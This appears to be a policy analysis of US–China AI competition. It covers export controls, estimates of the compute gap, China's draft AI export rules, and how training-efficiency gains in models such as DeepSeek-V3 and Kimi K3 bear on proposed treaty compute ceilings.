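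Chinese suppliers have gained market share at home. The research firm TrendForce expects them to take nearly 80% of the domestic market for AI servers in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. The Straits Times puts Chinese chips at only about 41% of the market in 2025, so the two sources must be counting different things. Neither figure shows that Chinese chips are good enough or numerous enough, because a government that blocks imports will raise the domestic share even if its companies would rather have bought Nvidia's.

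Many Chinese companies would buy American chips if the controls were lifted. Some buyers already turn to smugglers because they are not satisfied with Huawei's chips, and before the November rule the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented chips abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. When the US announced that rule, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% at their lowest, while shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Investors evidently thought that cutting off American chips would hurt Chinese companies that train models and help those that make chips.

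So Beijing has to balance two industries, and the kind of relief on offer matters. H200s sold inside China take customers from Huawei more directly than chips rented in Malaysia do, which may be why, by Jordamøn's account, the government told companies to keep their Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations. Relief on chipmaking tools and design software would help both industries, and Beijing has shown plenty of interest in it. In April 2026, when Congress began considering the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of such tools further, the Commerce Ministry promised to "resolutely take necessary measures".

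If this reading of China's interests is right, Beijing would most value access to chipmaking tools, which is also the concession where a mistake would do Washington the most harm. A lithography machine, which prints the circuits on a chip, goes on producing for years, and its owner doesn't need a steady supply of American chips. Selling the machines would therefore use up leverage that the US would keep by supplying chips over time. Offering only H200s in return for a training limit would mean asking China to make a concession for chips it has already turned away. Newer chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, would be more attractive, but the US has never offered them, so nobody knows whether Beijing would turn them away too.

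### Minerals as an alternative price

China can also try to get relief from the controls by offering something other than a limit on AI, such as mineral exports. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls. The three materials go into semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

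In October 2025 China went much further with rare earths, announcing that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence for certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. The Commerce Ministry also announced closer review of exports connected to advanced chips and to AI with potential military uses. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) notes that the rules resemble US controls on chips made abroad with American technology, and that a ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to an American expansion of export controls ten days earlier.

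Within weeks Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended the ban on the three materials until November 27, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China halts export ban to US of some 'dual use' materials* (2025). On November 24 China extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, although letting it lapse would have been an easy way to punish the US for the rule on remote access. The pause on further rare earth controls expires on January 10, as does much of the rest of the truce.

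China has retaliated on a smaller scale when it thought the US had broken its word. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) describes five measures that China took on August 5 in response to American restrictions on Chinese communications equipment, drones and suppliers from Xinjiang. They included new export controls on items for American drones and sanctions on seven US companies. The Commerce Ministry said the American steps seriously violated the consensus between the two leaders. CISTEC also recorded that in June the ministry banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten US companies, two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to a list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

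These trades weaken the case that China would accept a training limit to get relief. Minerals have already helped it regain access to the H20 and secure a year in which Washington mostly held off on new technology restrictions, without inspectors or any limit on Chinese AI. But minerals have not gotten it the best chips or the best tools, and the November rule shows that even the freeze was fragile. American officials, meanwhile, complain that rare earth magnets have arrived more slowly than China promised. If China wanted the controls lifted entirely, it would probably have to offer more than minerals, and a limit on AI is one of the few larger things it could offer.

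### China's draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on AI. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. In answers reproduced in Chinese by ITHome (2026), the spokesperson described the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, said its purpose was to keep AI safe and under human control, and said most AI technology could still be exported freely.

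Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's leading models. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, confirms that any one of these conditions is enough. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) lists further restrictions on AI chip designs at 14 nanometres or below and on the technology of clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips.

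Analysts have read the draft partly as an answer to the West. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors calls it "more than routine maintenance" and a signal that Beijing will not stand still. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia sees it as a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Beijing might one day offer to relax these rules if Washington relaxed its own. For now, they would not hurt American users much, because Chinese companies could still sell access to their models over the internet without an export licence, and new open-weight releases would qualify for automatic licensing.

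The ministry also promised automatic licences for technology that Chinese companies export to data centres they build and run abroad, or export to have their chips made abroad. Officials would have had little reason to make either promise if they thought China no longer needed foreign computing and factories. This is some evidence that Beijing still values relief from the US controls, even though it turned away most of the H200s.

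The 10^26 FLOP threshold is the one the US used in the Diffusion Rule. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was thought to have crossed it by October 20, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Crossing it would affect what a company may export but not how large a model it may train, so the draft doesn't show that China would accept a cap on training compute or a threshold above which training requires a license. It does show that Chinese regulators treat training compute as something they can measure and write into law. They also added the parameter test, which catches some Chinese models that stay well below 10^26 FLOP because they use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

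The draft was open for comment until November 15, but one part applied from the day of publication. Companies must register before they export any technology on the list and judge for themselves whether it falls within the limits. Chinese developers near 10^26 FLOP will therefore need to track their training compute even without a treaty.

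## How large China's compute gap is and where it is heading

The compute gap between the US and China largely determines how soon a Chinese model will reach 10^26 FLOP and how far ahead American companies will be by then. The four views of China's interest rest on different guesses about this gap. China has more reason to want a low ceiling if the American lead will last, and a high threshold or delay if the lead is closing. Trading restraint for chips makes sense to Beijing only if the gap persists more because of American policy than because of the state of China's own factories.

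Published estimates of the gap range from 3 to 1 to about 50 to 1, mostly because analysts count different things.

### What the published ratios count

Counting chips gives the smallest ratio. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, and China would have 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. CSIS notes that the gap in computing power is larger because American chips are faster. It is probably much larger, since the Chinese total includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips. An H20 performs about 15% as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so 1.9 million of them equal fewer than 300,000 H100s.

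Measured by total supercomputer performance, the United States leads China by about 5 to 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes 75% of the performance in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites nearly the same shares, 74% and 14%, from a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025. A dataset of known supercomputers can miss those that their owners keep secret, and anyone with smuggled chips has a reason for secrecy.

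*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects a US lead of 6 or 7 to 1 in 2027 unless Washington enforces its controls much more strictly. The Chinese total includes rented chips, so a chip in Virginia rented to a Chinese firm could be counted on both sides.

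The best-known ratio, 16 to 1, comes from the Institute for Progress and compares companies. According to ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Others have since presented this as a ratio between countries. For example, 80,000 Hours writes in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the United States has "roughly 16 times China's AI computing power".

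The national reading fits badly with the institute's other numbers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the institute's estimate that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents (chips of any kind that together match that many H100s). A sixteenfold gap would give the United States about 74 million. But the institute puts American production in 2026 at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so 2026 production equals roughly 17 million H100-equivalents, and earlier years produced much less. A sixfold gap would give the United States about 28 million, which is easier to believe.

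Both ratios can be right if the leading American laboratories use a larger share of their country's compute than the Chinese ones do:

laboratory gap = national gap × (US laboratories' share ÷ Chinese laboratories' share)

If, hypothetically, a US laboratory had 40% of its country's compute and a Chinese laboratory had 15% of its own country's, a sixfold national gap would become a sixteenfold gap between the laboratories. People in Chinese laboratories feel the shortage. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called computing scale their most significant disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

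The largest ratios describe one year's production. The Institute for Progress estimates that, without exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on the numerical precision used to rate Nvidia's Blackwell chips. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of about 50. The ratio between the two countries' total stocks of compute would rise towards these figures only if they held for years and China got no American chips.

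| Estimate | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 3 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | performance of known AI supercomputers | 5 |
| Rhodium Group | compute in the US and compute available to Chinese firms, 2027, without stricter enforcement | 6 to 7 |
| Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk | compute available to leading laboratories | 16 |
| Institute for Progress | compute produced in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 |

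A ceiling limits a single training run, and one company normally trains each model, so the laboratory gap is the most directly relevant. The national gap matters more if the Chinese government can make companies pool their chips.

### Where China's computing power comes from

China gets its AI compute from chips it imports legally, makes itself, smuggles in or rents abroad. Nobody outside China knows the total with much confidence. In April 2026, two ChinaTalk writers estimated it independently, one by counting chips and the other by working out how much compute China's AI companies and their users need. They arrived at 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, whose writer concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A few months later, the Institute for Progress estimated 4.6 million. By November, ChinaTalk had a new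 model, which implies about 6 million if nearly all the rented chips are in clusters large enough for frontier training.

Some of the increase is real growth. According to official figures in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), China's AI computing power was 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second). At that rate, 2.7 million in April would have grown to about 4.5 million in November, so growth could explain the institute's estimate but not ChinaTalk's.

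If the official figure refers to 16-bit operations, it is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s. Subtracting rented and smuggled chips from the institute's 4.6 million leaves a similar number, and Chinese statisticians may not count those chips.

China's legal imports have mostly been slowed-down Nvidia chips, and how many faster ones arrive now depends partly on Beijing. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, according to Esposito and Sergi's *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (2026). Those chips would have increased the institute's total by over 40%, but Beijing has in effect blocked their import, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work, which are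 designed for games and graphics and fall just under the limits in the export rules. Hindustan Times adds that a large number of H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, so Beijing could relieve a shortage fairly quickly by admitting them.

**Domestic chips.** Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, but its chips are slower than Nvidia's and it makes fewer of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the much more generous assumption that Huawei will produce two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the computing power Huawei produces would fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026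 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's is growing faster.

Two suppliers limit Huawei's output of AI chips. SMIC, which makes its processors, can't buy the most advanced tools and has limited capacity, although Jordamøn reports that it planned to double its production of 7-nanometre chips in 2026. CXMT makes high-bandwidth memory, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. 80,000 Hours says that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. A low yield can improve quickly once engineers find the fault. If CXMT raised its usable share from a fifth to three fifths, it would triple its supply without adding capacity. This is one way China's chip production could exceed expectations.

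Forecasts of market share make the Chinese industry look stronger than this. TrendForce (2026) expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. The Institute for Progress expects about 65% of China's computing capacity in 2027 to come from chips designed in the United States. The two forecasts are compatible because TrendForce counts only one year's sales inside China, while the institute also counts older, smuggled and rented chips.

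Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end is fairly secure, and the rest is an estimate of undocumented smuggling. The Institute for Progress estimates the share at a fifth, but of a later and larger total. Enforcement seems to work where governments try it. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

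**Remote access.** In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute. *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, which ChinaTalk published on November 17, put the share at two fifths. A week later, ChinaTalk's new model put it at a fifth, close to the institute's estimate of nearly a quarter. Among chips in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, ChinaTalk estimates that a third are rented, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Before the November rule, the institute expected Chinese companies to rent 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million at the end of 2027, out of a total of 8.8 million. Without rented chips, the 2027 total would be 6 million.

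Estimates of China's total compute vary so much that any single ratio needs wide margins of error. If China has twice as much compute as an analyst thinks, a gap the analyst puts at 12 to 1 is really 6 to 1. That error would be as large as the effect Rhodium expects from strict enforcement in 2027.

### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group projects the gap in 2030 under two American policies. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American AI compute, but through the large American cloud companies. In its enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress shut off unauthorised remote access, stop chip smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales to China. Rhodium gives a result for each policy under both weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production. The table shows the compute installed in the United States for every unit available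 to Chinese firms.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese output | 2030, strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

For the next year or so, American policy affects the gap most. Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 gap from 6:1 to 12:1, which halves the compute Chinese firms can use for a given American stock. By 2030, Chinese production matters just as much. If Chinese factories succeed without American help, the gap is 5:1, the same as if they disappoint but China has American help.

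The table also gives a rough idea of how much relief from export controls would benefit Beijing. In 2030, Chinese firms would have 3.4 times as much compute under the transactional policy as under strict enforcement if Chinese output stays weak (17 ÷ 5), but only 1.7 times as much if output is strong. A Chinese government that expects strong output from its chipmakers would therefore concede much less for relief, and might not accept inspectors or a ceiling in return.

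American policy may also affect Chinese output. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance. If they are right, strict enforcement makes strong Chinese output more likely and a 17 to 1 gap less likely. Tighter limits on chipmaking tools would have the opposite effect, because SMIC already struggles to get the tools it needs.

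Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, since Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. The first weeks of the remote-access rule fit that expectation. Enforcing the rule would mean watching only a few buildings, because ChinaTalk finds that three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with Chinese tenants. The rule's exemption for recommender systems is a bigger problem. DayOne, which runs the two largest of those data centres, earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If American officials read the exemption generously, much of the computing in Johor could continue as before. But they returned, without acting on them, applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia, which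 would have nearly doubled China's rented compute.

The effect of a ceiling in FLOP depends on how much compute grows in absolute terms, and both countries' compute can grow while the ratio between them stays the same. The market research company IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast that China's AI computing power will rise from about 2,577 exaflops in 2026 to 10,524 in 2030, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That is a little over 40% a year. The compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown about fourfold every year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At the forecast rate, China's capacity would take four years to grow fourfold.

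The 40% annual growth that IDC and Inspur forecast is hard to reconcile with the high-threshold case, which assumed that China's largest run would triple each year. If Chinese companies kept using the same share of their chips for that run, it would grow from 3 × 10^25 FLOP to only about 1.2 × 10^26 in four years. The forecast may be too low, since IDC and Inspur have already raised it once and official figures show much faster growth in 2026. If it is right, Chinese companies could triple their largest run each year only by putting a much larger share of their chips into it.

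### Whether China can concentrate its chips

CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure because China only needs to gather enough chips for one of its laboratories to match the best American models. It compares this with nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require as many weapons as the other side has. When CSIS made the argument, the largest American runs used about 100,000 chips. China could already assemble that many, and could probably keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 and perhaps a million. CSIS expects the strategy to fail by about 2030, when one frontier model might need millions of chips and a mixture of smuggled, slowed-down and domestic ones would no longer be enough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* likewise projects that the leading machine in 2030 will have two million chips and cost $200 billion.

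If leading American models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, as Sacks claims, China already has enough chips for a training run of that size. A 100-day run would need about 290,000 H100s at the usual 40% utilization, or 6% of the Institute for Progress's total for China.

Yet no Chinese company seems to have come close. The largest Chinese model released as of October 2026 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fewer than 6,000 H100s, about one in 800 of China's total, could do that in a hundred days. The largest American run used about 50 times as much compute, a far wider gap than the one between the two countries' total compute or between their laboratories'. Developers also need chips for experiments and further training, so 6,000 understates what the company used. Even so, a national chip shortage can't explain why Chinese runs are this small.

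The chip shortage affects some Chinese AI companies more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get first choice of the best domestic ones, according to Hindustan Times. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make some of China's best models, have much less access to chips. The government could order the large companies to hand over chips, but they need them to serve hundreds of millions of users. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has already warned that training of its Hunyuan models will slow.

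The chips are also spread over many sites. China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to 24 Chasa. If those chips are half as fast as an H100, a centre with 10,000 of them would need about 16 years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that China intends to build clusters of 100,000 chips. At the same chip speed, one such cluster would still need more than a year and a half.

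The largest concentrations of chips available to Chinese companies have been abroad. By ChinaTalk's count, sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Used together, those chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in six weeks. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The November rule therefore cuts into the compute that best supported CSIS's argument. It may already be having an effect, since a source told Reuters that it could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later, according to Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

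Huawei's chips could not yet replace the rented ones. A run of 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days would take about 585,000 Ascend 950s, more than three quarters of the 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips Huawei aimed to make in 2026. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that China would need 300,000 of Huawei's earlier 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The Huawei cluster would use more energy, and dividing the work among so many chips would be harder. Nvidia also has better software and networking for very large clusters. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Blablová and Rahman, reports that the leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

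China could probably manage one training run at the scale of today's American frontier models if the government made it a national priority, but it would have to gather American chips from many owners. Even then, as RAND points out, the United States could run many more copies of its models as workers than China could.

### The run each path would allow

Rhodium's ratios, combined with several assumptions, give a rough estimate of the ceiling that would suit China on each path. The estimates below are inferences that neither Rhodium nor any Chinese official has made.

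Suppose the United States has 50 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about six times the Institute for Progress's forecast for China, and 200 million in 2030, which is a guess. Suppose also that China's largest run uses 1% of its compute for a hundred days at 40% utilization. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about the same share of an American stock of 28 million, while China's largest run now seems to take roughly an eighth of that share. An American run on the same terms would reach 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 2027 and 6.8 × 10^27 in 2030.

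| US policy and Chinese output | Chinese run in 2027 (FLOP) | Chinese run in 2030 (FLOP) | Ceiling that would suit China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement, weak output | 1.4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26, signed early |
| Strict enforcement, strong output | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 | about 10^27, or none until output has grown |
| Renting through US companies, weak output | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 | about 10^27 |
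| Renting through US companies, strong output | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 | above 10^27, or none |

China has the strongest reason to want a low ceiling if export controls are strictly enforced and its chip output is weak. Its largest training run would then grow only about threefold in three years, while the American lead would widen from 12-fold to 17-fold. A ceiling near 10^26 FLOP would remove almost all of that lead while constraining China little. If chip output were strong, China's largest run would grow about tenfold, and Beijing would soon regret signing the same ceiling. If China could also rent American chips, its largest run would exceed even the highest ceiling in the published proposals by 2030.

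Much of the compute in the third path's 2030 figure would belong to American companies, and Washington could cut it off. A cautious Chinese government might therefore plan around only the chips it controls and prefer a ceiling closer to 10^26.

Whether a licensing trigger applies to Chinese companies depends as much on the share of chips they use for one run as on the path China's compute follows. If China's largest run still used only about 0.1% of the country's compute, a trigger at 10^26 FLOP would exempt every Chinese company in 2027 under either policy. By 2030, it would exempt them all only if enforcement were strict and output were weak. A trigger at 10^25 FLOP would cover China's largest runs on every path. If Chinese companies raised the share to 1%, they would need licences under either trigger by 2027.

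Beijing has to decide its position on a compute ceiling before it knows how its compute gap will change. It can't predict American policy much better than anyone else, but it knows far more than Washington about how SMIC and CXMT are doing. If it offered to accept a low ceiling, American negotiators could reasonably infer that Chinese chip production was going badly, and might decide to keep the controls and wait. CSIS expects China to hide its production figures while it is the weaker side, so Beijing has a reason not to make such an offer even when a low ceiling would suit it.

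## How far efficient models weaken a compute threshold

The largest Chinese model released by October 2026 used about a fiftieth as much training compute as the largest American run, yet China's best models are only months behind. If Chinese companies can get this much out of so little compute, a low ceiling would set China back less than the worked example suggests. It would also restrain AI less, because developers could still find better ways to use the compute they were allowed. China's gain depends on where the efficiency comes from. Chinese companies could keep using methods they invented, but a ceiling might cut off the help they get from new American models.

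### DeepSeek-V3 and its training run

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rates it as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time, and puts its training cost at $5.576 million. American companies were spending tens of millions, according to 80,000 Hours, and in January 2025 the shock of DeepSeek's success took almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day.

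V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Most of its layers contain many small networks, or experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token while most of the others do nothing. Engineers call this design mixture-of-experts. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard estimate gives

training compute ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

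A model that used all 671 billion parameters on every token would have taken 18 times as much compute to train, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The real saving is smaller, because such a model would probably have been more capable.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's chips for China, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower interconnects. Slow interconnects are a serious handicap for mixture-of-experts models like V3, because the router keeps sending tokens to experts on other machines. Without changes, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the work so that chips sent one batch of data while they computed on another. V3 shows that good engineers could get around a limit on interconnect speed, but it is much weaker evidence about the controls since October 2023, which no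 longer rely on that limit.

The engineers also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. Short numbers cause rounding errors. DeepSeek reduced these by scaling the numbers in small groups, adding up the results at higher precision, and keeping the most sensitive parts of the model in longer formats. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

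A threshold in FLOP counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so low precision doesn't help a company stay under it. Low precision does help a company work within the chip controls, because the same run takes fewer chip-hours. Mixture-of-experts reduces the number of operations, which helps with both.

The chip time DeepSeek reported supports the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip would have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is 35% of an H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision and about 17% at 8-bit, a believable rate for a well-managed run.

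The $5.576 million figure is the total chip time, 2.788 million hours, multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, and presumably the cost of the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. A training threshold has the same gap, since it counts the final run but not the experiments that made it efficient.

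Training V3 would have been illegal under the 10^24 ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The run would have passed that limit after about 17 days, with nearly 40 days of training left. It would have been legal under a ceiling of 10^25, since it used about a third of that much compute, and it would not have needed a licence if licensing began at 10^25.

### Chinese models since V3

The same estimate works for later models if their developers publish the number of active parameters and training tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives both for Moonshot's 2025 model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives both for the large Pro and small Flash versions of DeepSeek's next generation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026. The table assumes that Kimi K3 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

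| Model | Active parameters | All parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
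| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2 × 10^25 |

The K3 figure is a guess, but it matches ChinaTalk's October figure for the largest Chinese model. If it is right, K3 took about six times as much compute as V3 did 19 months earlier. That is a little over threefold growth a year, which is what the high-threshold case assumed. But this compares only two companies' leading models, and V3 may not have been China's largest training run in 2024.

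All five models exceed the strictest proposed ceiling. V4-Pro falls just 3% short of 10^25 FLOP, so its legality under that limit would depend on how compute is counted. The standard estimate leaves out post-training and some of the computation that relates distant tokens to each other, so a full count could well put V4-Pro above the limit. For post-training, DeepSeek took the unusual approach of training a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics and coding, and then training one model to imitate them all. A treaty would have to specify whether the specialists' compute counts towards the final model.

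V4-Flash is the better evidence of rising efficiency. It took about a quarter less compute than V3, yet by DeepSeek's own tests it beats V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks even before post-training. With more time to reason before answering, it roughly matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks. A training threshold doesn't count this extra computation because it happens after training. DeepSeek has also reduced the computation needed for long reasoning. At a length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as V3.2. Under a ceiling, developers could still improve their models' results through longer reasoning, though the country with more chips could do more of it.

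Low prices are weaker evidence because they reflect the cost of running a model and the seller's profit margin, and give little indication of what a company could achieve in a training run of fixed size. A million output tokens cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, $15 from Kimi K3 and $50 from Anthropic's Fable, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

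These models also don't show that Chinese companies can manage without American chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips but didn't say in its report which chips it used for training, and US officials say it used smuggled Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* reports that Moonshot's disclosures about K3 suggest it used Nvidia chips made for export and chips from a second, unnamed supplier. The White House, however, says Moonshot used banned chips.

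### How a fixed ceiling loses its force

Suppose better methods cut the training compute that a given capability requires by a factor *g* each year. Then

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *g*^*t*

If *g* is 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in just over two years and 10^24 in just over four. The table shows how much this decline depends on *g*.

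| Yearly gain (*g*) | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | Compute needed in five years for what takes 10^26 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.7 years | 10^23 |

Estimates of *g* are rough. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that K3's training yielded about 2.5 times as much improvement per unit of compute as its predecessor's. That is the company's own figure for one generation of models, which may have taken more or less than a year. All past gains came while developers could test ideas in ever larger runs. Progress might slow under a ceiling, although the study of past innovations that informed the low-ceiling case found that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

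A fixed ceiling therefore delays a capability more than it prevents it. If training efficiency triples every year, a model as good as K3 would fit under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than three years, and a model as good as one that takes 10^27 FLOP today would fit in a little over six. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the members would have to lower the ceiling by two thirds every year, and inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller sites. The 16 H100s that the Scher draft allows outside monitored facilities would need about five years to reach the draft's ceiling, but after two years of these gains they could train an equally capable model in less than seven months. These gains are a large part of why the draft restricts research as well as training.

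China and the drafters would probably disagree about whether the ceiling should fall over time. A Chinese government that cares mainly about its relative standing would probably prefer a fixed ceiling, because it would limit American training runs while Chinese models kept improving underneath it. A ceiling that fell every year would soon forbid runs as large as those Chinese companies have already done. Beijing would have reason to accept that only if it shared the drafters' fear of what the models might do.

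### Whether scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient

One side of the dispute holds that the chip controls have prepared Chinese companies to do well under a low compute limit. An analyst told DW that the controls had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient", and Moonshot's president said that scarce compute forced his company to focus on efficiency, according to Fortune. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that Chinese labs lead the world in research on making models efficient. If every company had to stay under 10^25 FLOP, they would all train at about the scale of V4-Pro, where Chinese engineers have had a lot of recent practice.

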